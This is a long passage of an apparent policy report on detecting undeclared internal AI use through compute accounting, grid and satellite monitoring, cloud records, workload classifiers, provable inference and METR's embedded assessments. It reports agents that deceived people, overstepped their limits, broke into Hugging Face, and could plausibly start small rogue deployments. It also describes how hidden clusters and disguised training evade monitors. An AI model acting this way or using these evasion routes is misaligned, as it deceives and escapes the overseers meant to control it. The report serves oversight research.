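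Spending tables by Epoch AI allow a rough estimate of capital's share of research spending at three companies. In 2025, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing power for research and development and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else apart from inference, according to press reports of its projections. If all of the $2.9 billion counted as research, the capital share would be 4.1 ÷ 7.0, or 59%. Some of it surely went to sales, lawyers and offices, so the true share was higher. The same method gives at least 51% for MiniMax in the first three quarters of 2025 and at least 60% for Z.ai in the first half. The two Chinese companies spent a small fraction of what Anthropic did, and there is no reason to think they had automated their research to the same degree. The level of the capital share therefore reveals little about automation, and a change over time would be more informative.

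Even a change in capital share can mislead. A company that spends $6 billion on computing power for research and $4 billion on everything else has a capital share of 60%. If chip rents rise by half and nothing else changes, it will spend $9 billion out of $13 billion on computing power, and its capital share will rise to 69% without it having automated anything. Larger training runs and waste would also raise the share. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading capital share together with the distribution of compute, to see whether extra spending went on training or inference. Neither metric would reveal that a company had given false figures, or detect a small group of agents.

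### What should count?

Two honest accountants could calculate different cost or compute totals for the same model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven rules to prevent this. The rules are meant for laws that apply above a certain cost or amount of computing power, where a company may want to report low totals for its model.

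Their broadest rule is to count all the compute a developer uses to produce the finished system, including compute for work that turned out to be unnecessary and for work outside the final training run, such as preparing data. They argue that earlier guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and earlier draft guidelines from the European Commission contained exclusions that would let developers leave out much of this compute. One disputed exclusion covers discarded branches, versions that a developer trains and then abandons. These also matter for undeclared use, because staff can still run an abandoned version.

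Developers would not have to count free, openly available resources made by others. Regulators might still count anything a developer had itself released openly in, say, the previous six months, because otherwise it could publish a half-finished model and then exclude the work done so far. Developers also would not have to count work done only to reduce risks to society, such as testing a model for dangers to national security, so that the rules don't penalize them for being careful.

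The safety exemption makes sense for a legal threshold but would be a mistake in an account meant to find undeclared use. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests of their hacking ability, and a developer could easily describe such tests as work to reduce risk. Casper and colleagues partly solve this with another rule requiring an itemised report that an auditor can check. For each activity, the developer would describe its purpose, justify any exemption or estimate, and show the calculation. Exempt work would then still appear in the report, though it would be missing from the total.

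The remaining rules concern uncertainty and evasion. Developers could use reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, for instance when they buy answers from another company's model and can't see how much computation each one took. Regulators would set separate thresholds for cost and computing power, because a company can trade one for the other. For example, generating data with a model is cheap but takes a lot of computation, which a company could avoid by paying more for people to write the data. Regulators would also update the rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

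Separate records of money and computation would also help find undeclared use, because anyone hiding a project would have to keep it out of both. The benefit is limited for small projects, which make up little of the total spending. At $2 an hour, the 4,000 chips for the invented agents would cost about $18 million a quarter, compared with $4.4 billion for the whole fleet.

These rules cover only the computation behind one model. Casper and colleagues exclude human labour and operations, so an engineer's work writing training code adds nothing to the count. If an agent writes the same code, its inference arguably belongs in the count because it is computation used to produce the finished model. But the agent may help with six models in a week, and any division of its inference among them would be arbitrary. For an overseer interested in internal use, it would be simpler to record all such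 inference once, under the model the agent runs on.

### Distillation, synthetic data and reinforcement learning

In distillation, a developer trains a new "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Counting only the student's final training run can make a project look far cheaper than it was. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has a widely quoted budget of $6 million. DeepSeek produced it partly by distilling its more powerful R1 model, and the budget leaves out the cost of training R1.

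The teacher may be a model that the company has never declared. Generating 10 trillion tokens of synthetic data for the student, at 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, would take 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 0.13% of the invented company's capacity for the quarter. A hidden model could therefore supply most of the training data for a public one and still use too little compute to notice in the remainder. The student's records are a better place to look, because they should include the source of the data.

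The compute used to generate synthetic data also fits two entries in the identity, because the model is running inference but the output is for training. If one team records this compute as training and another records it as internal inference, the company will count it twice. If each team expects the other to record it, the company won't count it at all. Recording the type of computation and its purpose in separate columns would avoid both mistakes.

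Reinforcement learning is harder to separate because a single run includes both inference and training. The model attempts a task many times, which is inference. A grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely, which is training. By a common rule of thumb, learning from a token takes three times as much arithmetic as generating it, so if the model learns from every token it generates, generation makes up a quarter of the FLOP. But if generation runs at 5% utilisation and learning at 35%, generation takes up 70% of the chip time, so whether the run counts as mostly training or mostly inference depends on the unit used.

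Utilisation estimates are especially weak for reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for ordinary training, but for reinforcement learning their main text gives 5% to 20% and their technical appendix gives 1% to 10%. An overseer who converts chip-hours from a reinforcement learning run into FLOP could be off by several times.

Compute recorded as training can also include internal use. A developer might have a model fix real faults in the company's code and reward it when the fixes succeed. The company would then be training the model and using it internally at the same time. Recording this compute only as "training" would be accurate, but a regulator would not learn from the record that an unfinished model was changing production code.

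### Rented and shared chips

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave among the companies that rent it to them and other developers, and SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Renting helps overseers because each provider keeps records that the developer does not control, but each provider sees only its own share of the developer's use. Splitting one large training run between several clouds is technically difficult, whereas agents can run anywhere. Rental records are therefore more useful for limiting the size of a hidden training run than for finding hidden agents.

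An overseer would also need to know every company that rents computing capacity to the developer. Parekh reports that Anthropic's filing gives its future commitments to its main partners, including about $115 billion with Google Cloud. But Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, object that the company does not disclose how much it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They are concerned with investors, but these figures would also help a regulator, because payments are evidence of the capacity the company had last quarter rather than what may arrive over several years under its commitments.

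Some chips could be counted in two companies' accounts or in neither. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of those three cloud companies, according to Strauss and O'Reilly, so the accounting needs a rule for who reports the computation behind those sales. The 2024 breakdown for OpenAI probably leaves out the inference that Microsoft paid for when it ran OpenAI's models in its own products. If a cloud company's staff used a developer's model that the cloud company runs itself, the developer might have no record of it.

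Developers that belong to a larger company pose the opposite problem, since they can have access to many more chips than they usually use. Epoch AI's estimate of Google DeepMind's use ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between the laboratory, cloud customers and other AI work. Epoch AI also tentatively estimates that most of the world's AI computing power does not go to frontier AI. An account that covers only the laboratory's official allocation could balance even if an internal model were running on the company's other chips.

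### Why training thresholds miss internal inference

Running a model can soon take more compute than training it did, but the legal thresholds count only training compute. Suppose the invented developer's largest model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train, just below the American threshold, and the company uses a tenth of its chips to run it for internal work. At 40% utilisation, the model uses 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP a quarter, which is about three and a half times its training compute, and about fourteen times in a year. It still falls below the threshold, which a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would exceed even if it were never used.

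The computing power used in a company's final training runs can fall even while its research grows. Epoch AI found that the final run for GPT-5 used less computing power than the one for GPT-4.5. Over the same period, OpenAI's spending on computing power for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion a year.

Legislators could add a trigger for inference, requiring a frontier developer to report whenever its internal use passes a set amount of compute. The 10,000 agents use 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP a quarter, so a quarterly trigger would have to be around 10^24 FLOP to cover them, a hundredth of the American training threshold. It should apply only to companies that already build frontier models. Otherwise, it might cover any large business that runs a lot of AI bought from others. A trigger that low would cover nearly every frontier developer, which may be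 acceptable if they only have to report a few totals. It would still not distinguish agents that tidy up documents from agents that can start training runs.

### Which uses could accounting catch?

For the invented company, the last column gives the change in average utilisation that would produce the same amount of computation as the undeclared use. If the overseer's error is larger than this change, the overseer could mistake the use for ordinary variation.

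| Undeclared use in one quarter | FLOP | Share of capacity | Equivalent change in utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models running on a fifth of the chips | 6.3 × 10^26 | 20% | 8 percentage points |
| One large training run | 10^26 | 3% | 1.3 points |
| Ten trillion tokens of synthetic data | 4 × 10^24 | 0.13% | 0.05 points |
| Ten thousand agents | 1.6 × 10^24 | 0.05% | 0.02 points |
| One employee with 50 agents | 7.9 × 10^21 | 0.0003% | 0.0001 points |

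With an error of five points either way, only the first use would stand out. Good internal records might reduce the error to about one point, which would be enough to notice a missing training run of 10^26 FLOP. The other three uses are too small to detect with any realistic estimate of utilisation.

Complete records of chip-hours could reveal cases further down the table. If every job has an owner and a stated purpose, 4,000 chips that nobody has claimed should be easy to find. But agents often run on the same servers that handle customer requests, where an auditor would have to separate the agents' requests by account. Deliberately mislabeling a job would hide undeclared use of any size unless somebody inspected the job itself. Access logs would be a better way to find the employee with 50 agents, because they record who started an agent, on which model and with what permissions.

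## Can a company's account be checked from outside?

In the invented example, every entry in the account came from the company itself. To check an entry, an outsider needs evidence that doesn't come from the company. This evidence may be about capacity (how many chips the company could use), activity (how busy the chips are, and with what kind of computation) or purpose (what the work is for). Outsiders can learn a good deal about capacity, but to tell whether a model is doing undeclared internal work, they mostly need evidence about purpose.

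### From megawatts to chips

Large data centres are hard to hide because they draw a lot of power and turn nearly all of it into heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes finding sites through news reports and satellite images, then using the images, permits and company disclosures to estimate each site's power and computing capacity. Cooling equipment is especially useful because much of it stands outdoors. Analysts count and measure the units and their fans to estimate how much heat they can remove. According to TechSpot, Epoch AI considers cooling a reliable proxy for power, but its estimates can vary by up to a factor of two depending on how fast the fans turn.

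The next step is to estimate the number of chips from the power used. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) starts from Nvidia's rating of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, or about 1.28 kilowatts per chip. A busy server draws about 80% of its rated power, and cooling adds 30% to 110%. Newer liquid-cooled servers need about half as much power for the same computing capacity.

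Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest operating AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had 946 megawatts of IT power, which excludes cooling. At the rated 1.28 kilowatts per H100, that would run about 740,000 H100s. With newer servers, which use 0.66 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, it would run the equivalent of 1.4 million. An analyst who knew the cooling equipment but not the chips could be wrong by a factor of four. Permits and announcements of chip purchases can narrow the range.

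Epoch AI's catalogue concentrates on the largest sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the catalogue had located the facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Sales data cover far more chips. Epoch AI used them to trace 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them and another 1.12 million to China, which left 3.36 million with smaller companies or unknown owners. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so a sales record often names the owner rather than the company using them. Neither source shows what the chips are used for, and Epoch AI notes that companies may use the sites in its database to experiment on, train or deploy models.

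### How large could a hidden cluster be?

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect only data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100 equivalents. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 10,000 chips fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers, which only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

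These limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They treat the roughly one million chips that nobody can trace as a loose upper limit. Even 10,000 H100s, running at 40% utilisation, would complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in less than ten months.

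Researchers disagree about whether electricity records could expose smaller sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) argue that they probably could not, because a site with 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 megawatts and around 500 data centres worldwide already have capacity for more than 10 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart would track the chips instead.

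Parshall is more optimistic, and considers clusters of only 16 H100s. With cooling, such a cluster draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. Most businesses use much less power at night. In a sample of buildings that averaged over 50 kilowatts, only 0.8% had a load as steady as a cluster's. There is also a precedent. The Canadian utility BC Hydro compared the power it sent down its lines with the power its meters recorded, used the differences to locate cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that a typical site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts.

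Much of this disagreement is about access. Anyone can buy satellite images, but Parshall's method needs trustworthy meters across the grid and a utility that will share the readings. It also fails if a cluster shares a meter with a much larger business. Parshall assumes that a host must use at least five times as much power as the cluster, which leaves about 235,000 possible hosts in the United States for a 16-chip cluster. A run of 10^26 FLOP spread over two years would need about 130 such clusters. Inspectors choosing hosts at random would need about 5,400 visits (3 × 235,000 ÷ 130) for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Over the two years, that is 2,700 visits a year, compared with about 30,000 inspections a year by the US workplace-safety agency. The estimate assumes that inspectors never miss a cluster at a site they visit.

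A larger cluster can be hidden in fewer places. Training with 10^27 FLOP in two years at a single site would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts, and only about fifty American industrial sites use enough power to mask that demand.

These calculations are most useful against a developer that nobody knows about. A well-known AI company has little reason to build a secret data centre for undeclared internal work, since it can use the chips it already has. Parshall distinguishes completeness (an inspector has accounted for every chip) from correctness (the chips are doing what their owner declared). He addresses only completeness, but correctness is the harder problem for internal use.

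### Cloud providers' records

A company that rents chips leaves records with its cloud provider, which bills it for every chip-hour. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposed using providers as record keepers, verifiers and sometimes enforcers of AI rules. A bill doesn't show what the chips were used for, but usage logs could add when each job ran, how many chips it held and how much data moved between those chips. These logs are evidence that the chips were active, but they give only a hint of what the work was for.

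Customer checks, modelled on banks' identity checks, would require a provider to establish who is renting its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found such checks in two of them. The checks might expose a front company, but they would do little about undeclared use by a well-known company, because the provider already knows who that customer is, as Amazon does with Anthropic.

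A developer could also split its work among several providers so that none of them sees a reportable amount. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) explains that regulators could detect this only if each provider can reliably recognise training on its own machines. Providers may also be poor sources of evidence. Google rents chips to Anthropic and competes with it, so Anthropic would have good reason to object if Google kept detailed records of its research. Google DeepMind runs on its parent company's chips, so no independent provider holds its records.

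The billing records exist today, but a general duty to share them with a regulator is still a proposal. A US executive order of October 2023 required reports of training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but the duty fell on developers, and the government rescinded the order in January 2025.

### Telling training from inference

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) set much of the agenda for checking what chips do. In Shavit's scheme, software built into each chip would occasionally record a snapshot of the weights held in its memory. Developers would keep enough information about each training run to prove to an inspector how they produced those weights. Regulators would track chips from the factory onward so that nobody could assemble a large cluster outside the scheme.

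Two reports extended this into plans for verifying treaties between states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, some built into chips, some using separate devices and some relying on people, such as whistleblowers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar mixture. By Koopmanschap and Barten's classification, only Baker and colleagues would rerun declared jobs to see whether the results match, while only Harack and colleagues would use power consumption to look for hidden sites. Both reports mainly presented designs, and researchers tested some of the parts in 2026.

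Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They ran 162 different workloads on nine types of chip and trained a classifier to recognise the training workloads. It was right 98.2% of the time, but only 43% to 87% of the time on the hardest workloads, which the researchers had disguised.

A classifier with 98% accuracy can still produce many false alarms. Suppose a company declares 10,000 jobs as inference and 100 of them are really training. At the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured, the classifier would catch about 99 of the 100. It would also flag about 300 of the 9,900 real inference jobs, so about three in four alarms would be false.

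A larger difficulty is that the company's own software reports the readings. An operator could invent them or replay old ones while a hidden job runs, as Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They instead clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and used five-second recordings to separate training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy. The disguises they tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. An auditor who owns the probe doesn't have to trust the company's software, but does need access to the building and a way to prevent tampering with the probe.

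A power meter for the whole site would be less intrusive. Chips training a model together alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm that inference lacks. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm as it drifts. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The paper's best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but a full day's observation still caught at least 87% of disguised runs. In small-scale tests, training a model to the same standard with this disguise took 93% to 267% more computing power. However, all the power data came from a simulation, and other kinds of work may share the repeating schedule that the method detects.

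These methods could help enforce a ban or limit on training. They are much less useful for finding internal agents, because agents run inference, and even a perfect classifier would give their work the same label as a chatbot's answers to customers.

### Proving which model produced an output

Cryptography can show which model produced an output. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), published on 2 November, introduced FlashProve, a working prototype built with outside researchers. A developer publishes a fingerprint of a model's weights. It can then attach a proof to each output showing that those weights produced it, without revealing the weights. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that regulators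 could also use them to check that a provider's chips were serving approved models.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights. One H100 produced proofs for about 110 tokens a second, and checking the proof for a 1,024-token request took about 17 seconds on ordinary processors. Proving an output took 70 to 95 times as much chip time as generating it. The only earlier proof for the same model was far slower, taking 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. Anthropic's team also wrote machine-checked proofs that the protocol is sound. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match.

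A commercial developer needs to keep its model's weights hidden. *Sable* (2026), a rival system meant for auditing open models, does not hide the weights, so a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

Proving every output would still take many chips. The ten thousand hypothetical agents write 500,000 tokens a second, which would take about 4,500 H100s to prove at FlashProve's tested speed. But the agents' model uses about twelve times as many weights per token as Maverick. If the computation needed rises in proportion, the proofs would occupy more than 50,000 chips, or 5% of the company's fleet. An overseer could instead ask for proofs of a random sample. If 1% of outputs came from the wrong model, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

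However, the overseer can sample only from outputs it knows about. FlashProve can show that a declared model produced a given answer, but not that no other model was running on neighboring chips. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes schemes that would permit only inference from approved models, and notes that they must also account for undeclared computation. An overseer would have to compare the proven outputs with the chips' total work, which again relies on the accounting identity and is subject to the same errors.

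### Ten thousand agents on a known cluster

If the invented company ran its agents on its existing chips, each check would give roughly the following result:

| Check | What an overseer would see | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Satellite images and permits** | No change, because the site is already on the map | In use |
| **Site power meter** | At most 0.4% of the load, and no change if the chips would have been busy anyway | Meters in use; training detection tested on simulated data |
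| **Cloud bills** | Chip-hours the company already pays for | Records exist; routine reporting is a proposal |
| **Chip readings or a current probe** | Inference, correctly labelled | Tested in experiments; tamper-proof versions are proposals |
| **Proof of inference** | Nothing, unless every output must have a proof | Working prototype |
| **Snapshots of weights** | Possibly a model missing from the company's declared list | Proposal |

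Good electricity meters are accurate to between 0.1% and 0.5%, so the agents' power use would be near or below what they can measure, even on chips that had been idle. Snapshots are the most promising check in the table because they could reveal that an undeclared model exists. However, they would show nothing unusual if the agents ran on a declared model, and they would not reveal what the agents were doing.

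*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling inference and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. But these 15 are ready to use only if the organisation running the model cooperates, and none of the methods was adequate against a highly capable state.

### Published results, leaks and release dates

Outsiders sometimes learn about an internal model from what it has done. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a 1946 geometry problem, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). Each result shows that a model existed by a certain date,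 could do at least this much, and had worked on mathematics. Readers can't tell from the phrase "internal model" whether both results came from the same system, whether OpenAI later released it, or what else it was doing.

Anthropic gave more detail about its computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a project mathematicians had expected to take years. SiliconANGLE reports that an internal research model did the work using several dozen agents, which wrote 6 billion tokens. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* dates the run from 7 to 17 August. The company published the result on 4 September, so outsiders learned of the run four weeks after it began.

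At 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, writing 6 billion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a millionth of what the hypothetical company's chips perform in a quarter. The agents also used compute to read, and Anthropic's model may have been larger or smaller, but no satellite or power meter would have picked out the run. The public knows about it because Anthropic was proud of the result. A company has no similar reason to announce that a model reorganised its training data or failed at a proof, so a lack of published results is not evidence that a model is idle.

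Companies have less control over leaks, but leaks depend on luck. Fortune found the draft announcement of Claude Mythos Preview because somebody at Anthropic had left it unsecured. Hugging Face's log of the July intrusion was detailed but did not show which model was responsible.

An overseer can use release dates to estimate roughly how often a company is using an unreleased model. If a company releases a model every three months, and its staff start using each one two months before release, an unreleased successor will be in use two-thirds of the time. An overseer could reasonably ask about that successor even if nothing had leaked. But this method works only for models that are eventually released, so an overseer could not have used it to detect the prototype behind the Hugging Face intrusion.

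## What have evaluators working inside companies found?

An outsider can't use release dates to find a model that is never released, but someone working inside the company might come across it. In an embedded assessment, a company gives outside evaluators much the same access to its systems, staff and documents as an employee has, usually in its own offices. In most outside testing, the evaluator only sends tasks to a model over the internet and studies the answers.

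METR did most of the inside work that became public in 2026, some of it with Redwood Research. The exercises differed widely in size and aim:

| Where and when | Who | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, 16 February to 16 March | METR | Risks from agents used internally | Companies could withdraw silently and redact |
| Anthropic, three weeks in March | One METR researcher | Monitoring of internal agents | Covered only some of the monitors |
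| OpenAI, six days in July and August | METR and Redwood Research | Behaviour of the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion | No chance to query the model involved |
| OpenAI, three weeks | METR and Redwood Research | Monitoring of internal agents, as it stood up to 21 July | METR has not verified the repairs |
| Anthropic, 12 August to 29 October | METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people | How much AI speeds up research | Records and interviews only; heavy redaction |

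### Four companies in early 2026

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and agreed with it which non-public details could be published. In May, METR published a single report on all four companies, which they had no right to approve.

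In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR assessed whether the agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. It concluded that they plausibly could have started a small one but could not have made it highly robust. It also found that they could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

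This is a judgement about what agents could have done, and METR did not report finding a rogue deployment. The reference to an active investigation matters because a company must suspect something before it investigates. Compute accounting would also miss a small rogue deployment.

The terms of the exercise weaken it as a form of oversight. Any company could leave without explanation until it had approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then dropped out. Companies could also redact or anonymise details about themselves, and METR disclosed these changes only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

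METR explained that its work depends on good relations with the companies, so it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between them. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. These choices are understandable for a pilot, but an overseer needs comparisons between companies to know which one relies most on unreleased models.

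METR tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026 because it expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. As of 5 December, its home page listed no second report. METR's latest general update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models. The only picture of several companies at once is therefore almost nine months old.

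### Short exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the March exercise at Anthropic as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. (Charnock also led the disclosure proposal, with a different team.) One METR researcher spent three weeks testing part of the company's agent monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

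At OpenAI, evaluators had six days on site to study an incident that had unfolded over weeks. They could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they gave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also mentions a separate three-week exercise at OpenAI, which found vulnerabilities in the monitoring of internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected production.

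These exercises tested whether a company would notice an agent misbehaving, and outsiders quickly found gaps. None was designed to list the models in use or measure how much work those models did.

### How fast is Anthropic's research moving?

METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic came closer to measuring use. METR held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models.

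Most of METR's team judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by Epoch AI. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so researchers can compare models over long periods even as individual tests become too easy. METR's main estimate is that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

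The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the more basic problem that ability has no natural unit. The length of a "point" at the top of the scale depends on the analyst's assumptions about task difficulty, and assumptions that stretch the top of the scale make recent progress look faster. Across other reasonable choices, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

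The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. This may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR dated each of them from the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, which put it on the same timeline as released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. The recent internal models make that reading much harder to defend, so an outsider who tracked only released models would have had weaker evidence of a lasting change.

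### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest of these.

If progress rose to 1.9 times its old rate and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, or 0.72, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, derive the same figure from METR's estimates. They had not expected this level until five months later, at least in their published scenario, "AI 2027".

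*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the pace of progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.) Progress comes from more computing power and better software. If each had supplied half of the earlier progress and only software sped up, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Better software requires researchers' labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips doesn't speed up, labour has to become 3^2, or nine, times as productive.

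Cotra estimates that the speedup initially required was roughly four to nine times. It might be nearer ten today, because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR reasonably treated the polls as very loose evidence, since people answered by adding an emoji. The agreement with Cotra's calculation could easily be a coincidence, but if it isn't, the public index understates how heavily the company relies on its internal models.

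### The August risk report in public and in private

Anthropic's risk reports are its own account of the dangers its models pose. METR agreed with the February report that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this. The report relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

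For the August report, METR could compare the public text with a private version. The public text put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

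The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at 2. According to Cotra, the company crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that AI research automation is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

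The public statement was not false if the correct number was 1.97, and nothing in the comparison shows an intent to mislead. But readers of the public report would have learned only that the company was below the threshold, not that it was very close to it. Only someone with both versions could see the difference, and METR could publish a description of it only because Anthropic gave permission.

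### Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts from the autumn assessment to avoid helping rivals. According to Cotra, it also removed METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. METR published an analysis for the 1.9 figure, so the public can debate it, but has to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

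METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to put it together. Publishing everything would therefore not have settled the matter, but it would have let other experts examine the evidence, and they might have interpreted it differently.

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic asking for more information about the report. In the company's reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused to provide either the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The commercial argument is a good reason not to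 publish the figures, but a weaker reason not to show them to legislators in confidence, which White did not offer to do.

METR's independence also has limits. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. METR also noted that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the things evaluators need and would rule out those who hold equity in the company, though an evaluator without equity could still depend on the company for future access.

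### Inspectors whom companies cannot turn away

Access has widened since the summer. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. According to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, a Japanese news report, the team has six members with company hardware and office space, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also committed the company to giving independent evaluators employee-like access.

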